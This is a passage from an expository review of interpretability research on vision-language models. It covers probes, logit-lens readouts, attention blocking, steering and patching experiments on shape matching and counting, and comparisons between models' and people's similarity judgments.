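Probes show what a model's features contain, and interventions inside the model can show which of them affect its answers. For example, if changing only the part of a vector that carries a dog's direction switches the answer from "left" to "right", that part can affect the answer. Zhou and colleagues ran this kind of test by swapping vectors between images of a two-legged and a three-legged ostrich.

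Researchers can intervene by stopping some tokens from attending to others, adding a vector to an activation (steering), replacing an activation with one from another input (patching), or training the model a little further to see which errors disappear. All of these methods can mislead, partly because any large enough change will disrupt a model, so a fair test needs random changes of the same size for comparison. An edit with no effect is also inconclusive if later layers can recover the information from unedited tokens, as with the ostriches.

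### Recovering a cat's tail from the rest of the cat

In *LLMs Can Compensate for Deficiencies in Visual Representations*, Takishita, Gala and colleagues (2025) blocked attention to find out whether the encoder or the decoder identifies the parts of an object. A patch of striped fur could come from a cat's back, leg or tail, so a model needs information from other patches to tell which. They tested LLaVA-type models that all use the same 24-layer CLIP encoder on 567 photographs of people and six kinds of animal, with outlines around 2,840 parts.

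A researcher can block attention between two patches by setting their score to minus infinity before the softmax, which makes the weight zero. Takishita and colleagues used this method to cut each part's patches off from the rest of the image. When they isolated the tail, for example, its patches could still exchange information with one another, and so could the patches outside it.

They then read the patches with the logit lens, the method behind VELens, which treats a vector from the middle of the decoder as if it came from the last layer. With $h$ for the vector and $U$ for the decoder's output matrix, it gives every word a probability:

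$$p=\text{softmax}(U\cdot\text{LayerNorm}(h))$$

The score of a patch on the tail depends on how high "tail" ranks among the $|V|$ entries in the vocabulary:

$$r=1-\frac{\log(\text{rank})}{\log|V|}$$

In a vocabulary of 32,000, the right word scores 1 if it ranks first, 0.78 if tenth and 0.33 if thousandth. Each part gets the score of its best patch. The unaltered models averaged 0.8 or more, so the right word typically ranked about eighth or better.

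Blocking attention in the decoder alone lowered the scores only slightly, which suggests that the encoder normally does this work. Blocking it in both the encoder and the decoder made the scores collapse. But when the researchers blocked attention only in the encoder, the 13-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5 recovered most of the loss. The right words appeared in later decoder layers than usual, as one would expect if the decoder first had to do the encoder's work. Models with smaller decoders recovered less.

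The decoder couldn't supply the word "tail" from the isolated fur and its knowledge of language alone, since naming collapsed when the researchers blocked attention in both the encoder and the decoder. When they blocked the tail's attention only in the encoder, the cat's other patches still exchanged information there, and the tail's patches could attend to the earlier of these patches in the decoder. So the decoder was combining visual evidence it had received from the rest of the picture.

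Associations from text may still have helped. Once a patch receives "cat" from its neighbours, words associated with cats may rise in the ranking whatever the patch itself shows. The score counts only the name of the right part, so it doesn't measure whether "ear" and "paw" also rose in the tail's patches.

The decoder also couldn't make up for all the attention blocked in the encoder. Blocking attention in the encoder's last six layers made almost no difference to the largest model, but blocking it in the last 12 or 18 caused a lasting loss. Takishita and colleagues attribute this loss to low-level features from the encoder's first six layers. Their results point more to the middle layers, because blocking the first six layers as well as the last 18 added little to the loss.

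### Matching with and without names

All the parts in that test have names. *VLMs Need Words* (Shahgir, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proposes that VLMs depend on names to use visual detail at all. On this account, a VLM decides whether two things match by turning each into a word and comparing the words. When no word fits, it uses a rough description instead and often fails. This would explain why Fu and colleagues' direct readouts did so much better than the models' answers.

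In their tests, one picture contains a point, shape or face marked "REF" and another contains four lettered candidates, so random guessing would be right 25% of the time. For photographs of real objects, the researchers sorted the points by hand into those with a name, such as a bicycle's pedal, and those without, such as the joint between the handlebars and the stem. The familiar shapes were ten common ones, including stars and circles, and the unfamiliar ones were random squiggles. The familiar faces were those of celebrities each model could identify, and the unfamiliar ones were computer-generated.

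The models either answered directly with a letter or reasoned step by step first. For comparison, the researchers used a similarity readout like that of Fu and colleagues, taking it from the decoder layer that worked best. The table gives the results for two sizes of Qwen3-VL.

| To be matched | 2B, direct | 2B, step by step | 2B, readout | 8B, direct | 8B, step by step | 8B, readout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
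| Points with a name | 36.6% | 57.4% | 68.7% | 53.8% | 65.3% | 68.6% |
| Points without a name | 32.4% | 42.2% | 60.2% | 40.3% | 47.9% | 61.6% |
| Celebrities | 77.1% | 59.2% | 97.2% | 83.9% | 85.2% | 92.8% |
| Strangers | 41.1% | 37.4% | 70.8% | 65.7% | 63.8% | 74.1% |
| Common shapes | 54.1% | 97.3% | 100% | 99.7% | 99.9% | 100% |
| Squiggles | 29.0% | 27.3% | 74.2% | 57.1% | 37.7% | 86.1% |

The smaller model scored 29.0% on squiggles, barely better than guessing, although a readout of its own visual tokens scored 74.2%. On common shapes, step-by-step reasoning raised its accuracy from 54.1% to 97.3%. The written reasoning for photographs shows one way such reasoning can help. When a point had a name, such as "pedal", the models wrote it down and looked for a point with the same name in the second picture.

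Reasoning instead lowered the larger model's accuracy on squiggles, from 57.1% to 37.7%. Without a word for the shape, the model wrote partly invented descriptions and then relied on them. Gemini 3 Pro failed in a similar way when it described a route through tangled lines in *BabyVision*. Lacking a name doesn't fully explain the harm, though, because reasoning slightly helped both Gemma 3 models on squiggles and hurt the smaller Qwen model far more on celebrities than on strangers.

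The readout also did worse on things without names, so these were harder to match from the features alone. For the larger model, the better of the two answer scores fell by 19.5 points between celebrities and strangers, and the readout fell by 18.7, so nearly all of the drop on faces could come from the features. The results on shapes support the hypothesis much more strongly, because the better answer score fell by 42.8 points and the readout by only 13.9.

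### Words in the hidden states

Shahgir and colleagues applied the logit lens to the visual tokens to look for the names inside the models. In the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3, a token from a picture of a star decoded to unrelated words such as "and" for about 30 layers, then to approximate descriptions such as "pointed", then to "star" and finally to "five", presumably for the number of points. A token from a photograph of the singer Jungkook decoded to his name and then to "BTS", his band, while one from a squiggle decoded to "legs".

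They measured how well such words separate two shapes by the Jaccard distance, the share of words that the shapes don't have in common. With $A$ and $B$ for the sets of top words that the lens finds for each:

$$D_J(A,B)=1-\frac{|A\cap B|}{|A\cup B|}$$

If one shape gives "star", "pointed" and "red" and another gives "circle", "round" and "red", they share one of five distinct words, so the distance is 0.8. The average distance was higher for common shapes than for squiggles, and higher for celebrities than for strangers.

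This is consistent with the naming hypothesis, but the lens can decode "star" from a token even if the model matches the shapes by some other means. A star and a circle also look more different than two squiggles do, so their tokens might decode to more distinct words even in a model that didn't use names.

### Teaching names, and doing without them

If missing names cause the failure, supplying them should help. Shahgir and colleagues taught two models a name for each squiggle, using single images with at most two shapes so the models got no practice comparing across images. Different versions of the models learned ordinary nouns such as "cup", people's names, or random strings such as "0QK2Z2".

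| Names taught | Qwen3-VL-2B, squiggles matched | Gemma 3 4B, squiggles matched |
|---|---|---|
| None | 29.0% | 30.5% |
| Random strings | 62.8% | 65.1% |
| People's names | 70.2% | 41.0% |
| Ordinary nouns | 86.0% | 50.5% |

Every set of names helped both models. After training, the Qwen model's written reasoning took the expected form, for example labeling both "REF" and option D a "brick". In that model, the sets that produced the most distinct words under the logit lens also produced the most right answers.

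Part of the gain may also come from improvements in the model's visual features or in how it reads them, since it must learn to distinguish the squiggles to give each its own name. To separate this effect from the use of names, one could train a model to tell the squiggles apart without giving it a word for each.

A further experiment shows that the models can get better at matching without learning names. The researchers trained the same models directly on matching, using 1,000 pairs of pictures of squiggles. On new squiggles, the Qwen model's score rose from 28.8% to 98.7%. It also matched 82.2% of moderately complex mazes, up from 25.9%, although it hadn't trained on any mazes. Accuracy fell as the shapes became more complicated, to 61.4% on the most intricate squiggles and 62.8% on the largest mazes.

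The new shapes had no learned names, so the model must have compared them in some other way. Its logit-lens words were also less distinct than after learning ordinary nouns, even though it got more answers right. Training on squiggles also raised its scores by 16 points on faces and by 10.7 on points in photographs. Shahgir and colleagues conclude that VLMs learn to rely on names as a shortcut during their usual training, and that their design doesn't require it.

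### When the probe gets no help finding the shapes

The researchers gave the readout the locations of the marked shape and the candidates, as Fu and colleagues did in their tests. In November, Zhaoning Zhang (2026) repeated the comparison in *Seen but Unsaid* with a probe that instead uses only the vector at the answer position, the last position of the prompt.

The squiggles in this test were exact copies at new positions. All four candidates also appeared in the first picture, so a model could solve the task only by finding which one was marked. Qwen3-VL-8B answered 41% correctly. The probe at the answer position reached 64%, while a readout with the locations supplied reached 100%. That readout was nearly perfect even on the encoder's output, before the decoder. This is unsurprising because comparing the pixels directly would also find an exact copy, so the perfect score is little evidence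 of what the decoder could use.

When Zhaoning Zhang used the answer-position probe, the gap between the probe's accuracy and the model's was almost the same for squiggles and named shapes, differing by 1.8 points in the 8-billion-parameter model and 2.8 points in the 2-billion-parameter one. Names raised both accuracies, which suggests that they help the model make the comparison rather than express one it has already made.

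The larger model didn't take full advantage of names either. It could usually name the marked shape, and it could always find the letter next to a shape whose name it was given. Doing one after the other would have given the right answer about 82% of the time, but the model got only 63% right.

A model may favour certain letters, so Zhaoning Zhang also corrected the answers for such preferences. In the larger model, gaps of 21.3 points for squiggles and 19.0 for named shapes remained. In the smaller model, which produced Shahgir and colleagues' most striking figure, a gap of 6.0 points remained for squiggles and none for named shapes. This is weak evidence because the margins of error overlap, but the naming hypothesis may still hold to some extent in small models.

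The two studies also used different shapes and answer formats. Qwen3-VL-8B matched 99.7% of common shapes in Shahgir and colleagues' test, which left almost no gap to measure. The finding of equal gaps comes from a harder version, where names helped less. That result refutes the general claim that a missing name explains the gap between the information in a model's features and its answers, but names could still matter more in easier tasks.

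### Two places where a match gets lost

Zhaoning Zhang also used photographs to test two kinds of match that Fu and colleagues had tested: the same point in a changed view, and the same part on a different object. For Qwen3-VL-8B, the loss happened in different places.

| Task | Model's answer | Probe at the answer position | Readout given the locations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match an exact copy of a squiggle | 41% | 64% | 100% |
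| Match the same point in a changed view | 77% | 80% | 86% |
| Match the same part on another object | 44% | 43% | 60% |

With squiggles, some information about the right letter reached the answer position, but the model didn't use it. With parts of objects, the visual tokens held information that didn't reach that position, and the probe did no better than the model. A remedy for the squiggle problem therefore has to change how the model reads out its answer, while the problem with object parts needs a remedy that acts earlier.

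To test whether the answer depends on what the probe reads, Zhaoning Zhang edited the vector at the answer position. Telling four letters apart takes three directions, so the edits either removed the vector's component along the probe's three directions or made it two or four times as large. With $P_S$ for the projection onto these directions, $\mu$ for the average vector and $\gamma$ for the multiplier, the two edits are

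$$h\leftarrow h-P_S(h-\mu)\qquad\text{and}\qquad h\leftarrow h+(\gamma-1)\,P_S(h-\mu)$$

Amplifying or deleting this component changed accuracy by no more than 0.2 points in Qwen3-VL-8B and InternVL3.5-8B, even though a probe could decode the correct letter from it.

An edit at this position and layer can change the model's answers. When Zhaoning Zhang added a vector that directly favours a particular letter, more answers switched to that letter than with random vectors. But even a very strong edit switched only 2.8% to 3.8% of the answers about squiggles, so the layer offers little control over the output.

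The edits also had no effect on the task with changed views, where Qwen3-VL-8B was right 77% of the time. The model evidently compared the images there, so its answers must have used the comparison without relying on the edited component. The same could be true of some right answers about squiggles. The experiment shows that the model doesn't depend on the component the probe found, but the model could still use the same information from elsewhere.

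### The heads that compare two images

Each attention layer has many heads, which are attention operations that run in parallel, each with its own queries, keys and values. These VLMs encode each image separately, so only the decoder can compare two images. It does this when tokens of the second image attend to tokens of the first. Zhaoning Zhang selected the heads in which each candidate attended most strongly to its own copy, 32 in Qwen3-VL-8B and 16 in InternVL3.5-8B.

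Blocking these heads' attention to the first image lowered Qwen's accuracy on squiggles by 17.4 points in one test. But it also pushed the activations outside their normal range for 49% of the questions. On the remaining questions, accuracy fell by only 3.1 points, so much of the drop could have come from general disruption.

A gentler edit spread each head's attention evenly over the first image without changing the total. On squiggles, most activations stayed within their normal range, but accuracy fell by 17.2 points to 24.0%, which is no better than guessing. On changed views, accuracy fell by 32.2 points. None of the edits lowered either model's accuracy by more than 6.8 points when applied to any set of control heads. The models therefore use these heads to compare images on those two tasks. When the models had to match parts of different objects, the same edit lowered Qwen's accuracy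 by only 2.2 points and did not lower InternVL's, so the original models barely use the heads for that task.

Zhaoning Zhang next trained only the queries and keys of these heads, about 0.02% of the model's parameters, on 2,000 questions about matching parts. In other versions, Zhang trained different components on the same questions.

| Trained components | Qwen3-VL-8B, parts matched | InternVL3.5-8B, parts matched |
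|---|---|---|
| None | 43.0% | 35.4% |
| Selected heads | 71.2% | 60.5% |
| Random heads in the same layers | 67.7% | 58.4% |
| All layers, with a similar number of parameters | 79.2% | 72.8% |

Training so few parameters gained 25 to 28 points, mainly because the model was trained on the task. Choosing the right heads added only two to four points over training random ones, and spreading the training over all layers worked better than either.

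Zhaoning Zhang found better evidence that these heads matter by copying only their attention patterns from the models trained in all layers into the original models. This recovered 35% to 51% of the gain in Qwen and 21% to 30% in InternVL, while random heads recovered at most 7%. So even though training could change any layer, it changed how these heads compare the images. Putting the original attention patterns back into the trained models removed much less of the gain, so those models had also learned other ways to do the task.

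In the original Qwen model, wrong candidates also attended to the marked point, apparently because it was the only mark in the first image. They attended to it much less after training, which suggests what the training improved.

The studies by Zhaoning Zhang and by Shahgir and colleagues offer different explanations, but their findings overlap. In both, visual tokens held information that the answers didn't reflect, and names improved accuracy. Both also found that models can learn matching through direct practice and carry much of the skill over to other kinds of picture. Training on parts of objects, for example, raised Qwen's accuracy on changed views from 78.2% to 93.4%. But transfer can also be negative, as when training InternVL's selected heads lowered its accuracy on squiggles from 52.6% to 36.6%.

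This matters for shared concepts because people can judge that two squiggles are the same without having a word for either. Whichever explanation is right, the untrained models did this poorly but could learn to do it much better from a small number of examples.

### Steering a count towards the right number

Two studies from 2026 apply similar methods to counting. *The Count Is There, but Misaligned* (El-Shangiti, Nurgazy and colleagues, 2026) trained probes on the last position of the prompt in four VLMs, using pictures of one to nine objects. Most types of probe recovered the true number with scores above 80%, but the smallest model, InternVL2-1B, itself answered only 24% to 30% of the synthetic pictures correctly.

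To test whether the probes' directions affect the answer, the researchers steered InternVL2-1B along them. Let $w_c$ be the probe's weights for the count $c$, $y$ the true count and $\hat y$ the model's original answer. They changed the vector $x$ to

$$\tilde{x}=x+\alpha\cdot\text{RMS}(x)\cdot\frac{w_y-w_{\hat y}}{\lVert w_y-w_{\hat y}\rVert}$$

If a picture shows seven objects and the model says five, this pushes the vector away from "five" and towards "seven". RMS is the root mean square of the vector's entries, so the push grows with the size of the vector, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the push. On pictures of objects with different colours and shapes, accuracy rose from about 27% to nearly 46% at the best setting. It rose by 6 to 8 points on two of the other three sets of pictures. Pushes of the same strength in random directions had little effect or made the answers worse.

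The result shows that the probe's directions can influence the model's count. It doesn't show that the model was already using them, and the method can't be used to correct errors because the researchers needed the true count to choose the direction. Even with steering toward the true count, more than half of the counts were still wrong.

The added vector was also large. InternVL2-1B's vectors have 896 entries, so their length is $\sqrt{896}\approx 30$ times their root mean square. The researchers tried values of $\alpha$ from 5 to 65, making the added vector between a sixth and more than twice as long as the original. Such a large change may produce activations that never occur in normal use.

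El-Shangiti and colleagues attribute the errors to a misalignment: probes for the true count and probes for the model's own answer relied on largely different directions. But when features hold the same information in several ways, even two probes for the same count can use different directions, so the comparison needs a baseline showing how much misalignment appears between probes with the same target.

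They also used a probe that predicts whether an answer is wrong. When it flagged an answer, they told the model that the answer was wrong and asked again, which raised InternVL2-4B's accuracy from 34.6% to 50.2% on one set of pictures. Asking again about every picture gave 50.9%, so the probe's advantage on this set was that it reduced the number of repeat questions.

### Counting stones on a Go board

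Pang, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Visual Counting Bottleneck in Vision-Language Models*, built a small VLM to control everything it learned. Its decoder learned to count up to 99 characters in text, but the full model was trained to count black stones on Go boards only up to 49. It counted perfectly within that range and got every board with more black stones wrong, even though it had the words for the numbers up to 99.

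To find out whether the encoder was at fault, Pang and colleagues trained a probe to decide for each patch whether it held a black stone, and added up the results:

$$N_H=\sum_{i=1}^{L}f_{\text{probe}}(z_i)$$

Here $z_i$ is the encoder's vector for patch $i$ and $L$ is the number of patches. The total was right for boards with up to 120 stones. The paper calls this total the model's "hidden number" and concludes that the model represents the quantity but can't turn it into a word.

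They also blocked attention to the tokens for one to five of the stones that the probe had found, on boards with up to 49 stones. If the model's count depends on these tokens, hiding three stones should lower its answer by exactly three. The answer fell by exactly the number of hidden stones almost every time for up to three stones, and about three-quarters of the time for five. This is strong evidence that the model counts from the same tokens that the probe reads, at least on boards that it can count.

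The hidden number is weaker evidence, because the probe finds individual stones, each of which fills exactly one patch, and the researchers add them up. Adding up is most of what counting requires, so a correct sum doesn't show that the model ever had the total. The result shows that the encoder doesn't lose stones, but the decoder may still fail to count them.

Another test comes closer to measuring a sense of quantity. After practising with boards of up to 49 stones, the model had to determine whether a board and a line of text had the same number of items. Over much of the range from 50 to 99, it was right more than 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, even though it couldn't name any number in that range correctly. So it had some usable information about these larger quantities, though perhaps not an exact count.

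Pang and colleagues switched off attention heads one after another and found that, in about 74% of cases, the heads needed for counting stones did not overlap with those needed for counting characters. They infer that the model has no common concept of number for pictures and text. The training may partly explain the separation, because it never paired a picture of more than 49 stones with its number.

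On a much larger model, Qwen3-VL-32B, the researchers used only probes. On boards of 36 squares, the probe's total stone count was off by less than 0.1 on average, while the model's own accuracy fell to nearly zero by 15 stones. Since the stones were detectable, these errors look like utilisation failures, but no intervention confirmed this. The boards are also easy for an encoder, because the researchers matched each stone to one visual token and no stone hides another.

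### Sorting errors one at a time

The studies discussed so far explain errors on a whole task, while *Encoded but Disconnected* (Genpei Zhang, 2026) tries to classify individual errors by LLaVA-1.5-7B, Qwen2.5-VL-7B and InternVL3-8B. Most of the analysis uses POPE's questions about whether an object is present. The paper applies the logit lens to the last position of the prompt and finds that the right answer ranked first in at least one middle layer for 74.5% of LLaVA's errors, 91.0% of Qwen's and 68.5% of InternVL's.

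Each error then gets one of three labels. If the wrong answer follows the model's general leaning towards "yes" or "no", the label is "prior-override". If it goes against that leaning but a middle layer had favoured the right answer, the label is "encoded-but-disconnected". The remaining errors count as perception failures. These labels are less informative than they sound, because the first depends only on which answer the model gave. If a model leans towards "no", every wrong "no" is labelled "prior-override", even if the encoder lost the object entirely.

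The signal in the middle layers may not be visual evidence either. The middle layers had favoured the right answer in 95% to 100% of cases where a model wrongly answered "no", but in less than 5% of cases where it wrongly answered "yes". Middle layers that leaned towards "yes" for every photograph would produce the same pattern. LLaVA's figures fit this exactly. Of its 200 errors, 149 (74.5%) were wrong "no" answers, the same as the share of errors in which a middle layer supposedly held the right answer.

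Genpei Zhang then tested whether these middle layers affect the output by patching in vectors from questions that the model had answered correctly. This corrected 0 of 50 answers for LLaVA, 0 of 44 for Qwen and at most 1 of 50 for InternVL at any one layer and position. Patching single heads in Qwen corrected none in 12,600 attempts. The paper concludes that the models don't use the answer in their middle layers.

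The choice of vectors undermines this conclusion. To prevent a patch from carrying over the right answer, Genpei Zhang took vectors only from questions with the opposite answer. Suppose a model wrongly says "no" when asked whether an image shows a dog. The patch comes from a question where "no" was correct, and it succeeds if the model changes its answer to "yes". There is little reason to expect a vector that supports "no" to cause that change, whether or not the model uses its middle layers.

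One head in InternVL was an exception, and patching it corrected 13 of 50 errors. In a second sample, the patch corrected 16 of 50, but random noise of the same size corrected 7 and setting the head's output to zero corrected 5. Some of the patch's effect may therefore come from disturbing the head rather than from the information in the patch.

The paper also tries a different remedy for each error label. Adding a middle layer's prediction to LLaVA's final scores corrected 122 of 142 "encoded-but-disconnected" errors and none of the 51 "prior-override" errors. A middle layer that always favoured "yes" would produce the same pattern, because adding its prediction would correct wrong "no" answers and leave wrong "yes" answers unchanged. It would also make some correct "no" answers wrong. Genpei Zhang reports that no single remedy raises accuracy when applied to the whole benchmark, and that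 the corrections depend on knowing each error's label in advance.

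## Comparing models' visual judgments with people's

A probe can find information in a model's features regardless of how those features are arranged. Suppose a model's features distinguish dogs from fish and grass from tiles. People would usually group a dog on grass with a fish on tiles, because both are animals. The model might give more weight to the ground and place the dog closer to a lawnmower on grass. Probes for both distinctions would still succeed, even though the model wouldn't group the pictures as people do. Researchers test for this by comparing patterns in people's and models' similarity judgments.

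### The odd-one-out task

In the odd-one-out task, a participant gets three objects and chooses the one least like the other two. Given a dog, a horse and a car, most people would probably choose the car, but someone thinking about transport might choose the dog. Nobody tells the participants which properties to use, so their choices indicate which ones matter to them.

Much of this research relies on THINGS, a collection of photographs of 1,854 everyday objects. There are about 1.06 billion ways to choose three of them, and 12,340 people judged 4.7 million of these triplets, or 0.44%. Researchers estimate the rest by fitting a similarity space. Each object $i$ gets a list of numbers $x_i$, and a program adjusts the numbers until they predict people's choices as well as possible. Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction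 levels*, give the probability that a person pairs $a$ with $b$ and rejects the third object of the triplet $\{i,j,k\}$:

$$p(a,b)=\frac{e^{x_a\cdot x_b}}{e^{x_i\cdot x_j}+e^{x_i\cdot x_k}+e^{x_j\cdot x_k}}$$

Suppose there are two dimensions, "animal" and "transport", and the dog scores (2, 0), the horse (1.5, 1) and the car (0, 2). The dot product is 3 for dog and horse, 2 for horse and car, and 0 for dog and car. The formula predicts that 71% of people will reject the car, 26% the dog and 3.5% the horse.

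The program starts without any named properties. In *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models*, Du, Fu and colleagues (2024) used a version that allows no negative numbers and favours zeros, so a few nonzero numbers describe each object. They then labelled each dimension based on the objects that scored highest on it, using labels such as "animal-related".

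### Correlating two sets of similarities

Representational similarity analysis compares how two systems organise the same objects. For each system, it lists the similarity of every pair of objects, and it then correlates the two lists. With $s_p$ and $t_p$ for the similarity of pair $p$ in the two systems, and bars for averages, the correlation is

$$r=\frac{\sum_p (s_p-\bar s)(t_p-\bar t)}{\sqrt{\sum_p (s_p-\bar s)^2\,\sum_p (t_p-\bar t)^2}}$$

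A set of 48 objects has 1,128 pairs. The two systems only need to have the objects in common, so the method can compare people's choices with a network's features or with brain scans.

A high correlation can hide complete disagreement about detail. Take 24 animals and 24 tools, and suppose that both systems give pairs within a group an average similarity of 0.7 and pairs across groups an average of 0.3. Let the similarities vary around these averages with a standard deviation of 0.1, independently in each system, so that the systems have nothing in common on which animals are most alike. The division into two groups contributes a variance of about 0.04, and the unrelated details contribute 0.01. The correlation is then

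$$r\approx\frac{0.04}{0.04+0.01}=0.8$$

A correlation of 0.8 across a varied set of objects may therefore mean only that a model and people share the broad categories.

### Humanlike dimensions in a model's choices

Du and colleagues gave two early models the same 4.7 million triplets that people had judged. Gemini Pro Vision 1.0 received the photographs, while GPT-3.5, which can't process images, received each object's name and a definition. The researchers kept 66 dimensions for each model to match the 66 that earlier work had found for people.

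| | GPT-3.5 (text only) | Gemini Pro Vision | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| New choices that the dimensions predict (guessing: 33.3%) | 56.7% | 63.4% | 64.1% |
| Best possible score, given inconsistent answers | 65.1% | 73.8% | 67.2% |
| Objects assigned to the right one of 18 categories | 83.4% | 78.3% | 87.1% |
| Dimensions that closely match a human one | 31 of 66 | 42 of 66 | – |
| Dimensions needed to describe an object well | 3–8 | 2–10 | 7–13 |

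Gemini's dimensions included animals, food and vehicles, as people's did, and also some visual properties, such as roundness and graininess. Du and colleagues also compared the dimensions with brain scans of people looking at photographs of natural scenes. In one analysis, Gemini's dimensions matched brain activity about 85% as well as dimensions fitted to human choices did, and better than CLIP's did.

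Gemini made many of the same main divisions as people, even though it wasn't instructed to consider whether something was an animal or food. This is strong evidence that Gemini and people share concepts for kinds of objects.

Du and colleagues report that the dimensions reach 85.9% of the best possible score for Gemini and 95.4% for people. These figures make the fit look closer than it is, because guessing alone scores 33.3%. Measured from that baseline, the dimensions capture 74% of what is predictable in Gemini's choices and 91% in people's.

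The models also lacked some dimensions found in people's judgments, including "red", "white", "black" and "tubular". The missing "red" dimension shows only that Gemini seldom chose by colour; it may still be able to detect red. People used more visual properties, while the models divided familiar categories more finely, for example by separating vegetables from other food.

### How much of the structure text can supply

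GPT-3.5 was given no photographs, but its dimensions sorted objects into categories better than Gemini's did. Definitions probably helped, since a definition of "terrier" usually includes the word "dog". Humanlike grouping by category therefore doesn't have to come from vision. Gemini may have used a photograph mainly to recognise the object and then chosen using what its decoder had learned from text, much as some VLMs match shapes by name.

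In a smaller test, Du and colleagues compared people's similarity judgments for 48 objects with Qwen2-VL-7B's odd-one-out choices and, separately, with its visual features. The model's choices correlated with people's judgments at 0.70, while the cosine similarities of its encoder's features correlated at only 0.42. The choices of Llama 3.1, a text-only model, correlated at 0.51, also higher than Qwen's visual features.

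Of the studies comparing models with people, this one most directly supports the idea that language makes a VLM appear more humanlike than its visual features are. However, as with CLIP-blind pairs, cosine similarity may understate what a decoder could extract. The researchers also took the features from the encoder's last layer, which may not be the most humanlike one. *Can neural networks model the human perception of geometric shapes?* reports that encoders of this general type, when trained on images with text, agreed best with people in their middle layers.

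Text has limits as a source of human concepts. *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) compares models' representations of about 4,442 words with people's. An earlier version, *Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?* (2023), reports close agreement on properties such as emotion and weaker agreement on sensory and motor ones. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5, and the researchers link its gains to visual training, but the models differed in other ways too, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of images. Similarly, Du and colleagues found that a text-only model's choices agreed better with people's when they gave it descriptions of the particular photographs, with details such as colour and texture.

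In *Visual Categorization*, Wang (2026) discusses experiments in which monkeys, which have no language, learned to sort pictures. The monkeys could apply many rules to new pictures, including separating animate from inanimate things, but they failed on culturally defined categories. They behaved more like networks trained only on images than like people. At least some broad categories can therefore be learned from vision alone, while others seem to depend on human culture or language.

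### Whether networks converge

Gemini and GPT-3.5 arrived at overlapping dimensions from different inputs. In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed a general explanation, the Platonic representation hypothesis. It holds that networks trained on different data and for different purposes are "converging to a shared statistical model of reality" (quoted in *MAME*). On this view, photographs and text both carry information about the same world, so networks that learn enough from either will come to represent it in similar ways. People learn from that world too, so they might also represent it similarly.

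The overlap between text-only models and people fits the hypothesis. *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (2025) reports that language models' representations of concepts approach a common structure, which predicts human judgments and matches brain activity. But people wrote the text, took most of the photographs and decided what to mention in the captions. This evidence therefore can't show whether networks are converging on the world itself or on human descriptions of it.

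Other results show that convergence is incomplete. Muttenthaler and colleagues found that vision models trained for different purposes organised images quite differently, especially those trained to classify pictures. *MAME* reports good agreement between people and networks on high-level features but a mismatch in low-level processing, which handles simple patterns of light and dark. These differences don't refute the hypothesis, which describes a trend, but they mean a user can't assume any particular encoder has a humanlike structure.

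Two networks can also agree with each other and still differ from people. For example, they could group pictures the same way because both rely on texture where people rely on shape.

### Broad categories and fine distinctions

Muttenthaler and colleagues collected a new set of human odd-one-out judgments, called Levels, to separate broad agreement between models and people from agreement on detail. Some triplets contain three very different things, some contain three things from one category, and others contain two pictures from one class and one from another. The researchers compared vision models' features with the answer most people gave. The last column below shows how much people agreed with one another.

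| Triplets | Guessing | Most vision models | After retraining | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very different things | 33.3% | 36.1–57.4% | 65.7–68.6% | 61.9% |
| Things from one category | 33.3% | 46.0–57.7% | 58.9–62.9% | 65.9% |
| Two from one class, one from another | 33.3% | 70.4–93.7% | up to 93.2% | 89.2% |

On triplets of images of very different things, an ordinary image classifier scored 36.1%, barely better than guessing. It placed lizards close to some plants and fruits because of similar textures, colours or backgrounds. When two of the three images came from the same class, though, classifiers came close to or exceeded the level of agreement between people. Training rewards classifiers for separating lizards from fruit, but not for placing lizards closer to fish than to fruit.

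Muttenthaler and colleagues conclude that vision models capture similarities between closely related things but not the wider organisation of human concepts. This conclusion fits the classifier better than it fits DINOv2, which did best of the original models on triplets of very different things. DINOv2 was 4.5 points below human agreement on those triplets and 8.2 points below it on triplets of things from one category, so it fell further short on fine distinctions.

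DINOv2, which was trained without any text, outscored the encoders trained on captions when the objects were very different. Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro did about as well as the better vision models or slightly better. A language decoder contains the information that lizards and fish are both animals, but on this test that information brought the models' choices little closer to people's.

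When three things have little in common, there may be no right answer, and people agreed with one another only 61.9% of the time. The retrained models scored higher than that because they were compared with the majority's choice, which is more stable than any one person's, so their scores don't mean that their judgments are more humanlike than people's.

### Retraining on human judgments

The retraining began with a large vision model and the human choices from THINGS. Muttenthaler and colleagues left the model's features as they were and learned only a matrix $W$ and a vector $b$ to rearrange them:

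$$x' = Wx+b$$

A penalty kept $W$ close to a simple rescaling, so that neighbouring images would mostly remain neighbours. The rearranged features predicted 61.7% of human choices on test triplets from THINGS, compared with a ceiling of 66.7%. So the original features already contained most of the information needed for humanlike choices, but arranged differently.

The researchers used this model as a teacher for other vision models. They sorted more than a million ImageNet pictures into 500 clusters by the rearranged features and drew 10 million triplets, each with two pictures from one cluster and one from another. The teacher estimated how likely people would be to choose each picture as the odd one out, and the researchers trained the other models to match these estimates.

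After this training, the models represented lizards as closer to other animals and further from plants. Their representations also became much more similar to one another, which shows that training on human judgments can produce a convergence that ordinary training had not. The models' uncertainty became more humanlike too. On triplets of very different things, its correlation with people's response times rose from between −0.01 and 0.18 to between 0.48 and 0.51.

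The models' accuracy improved in 32 of 40 tests where they had to learn a category from one example. It also rose by up to 9.5 points on a set of photographs that models often misclassify.

However, the training judgments were about kinds of object, so learning from them did not require a model to distinguish a dog facing left from one facing right. Pictures from the same everyday category also tended to move closer together in the models' encodings. A model could therefore group objects more as people do without getting better at judging orientation or counting.

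### Tasks that people solve by serial attention

Odd-one-out judgments also aren't very informative about tasks that require people to inspect a picture bit by bit. *Visual serial processing deficits explain divergences in human and VLM reasoning* (Budny, Ghods and colleagues, 2025) proposes that VLMs fail on tasks where people attend to one part after another. The researchers used people's response times as a measure of how much serial attention a task needs, and tested GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen2.5-VL on three kinds of task.

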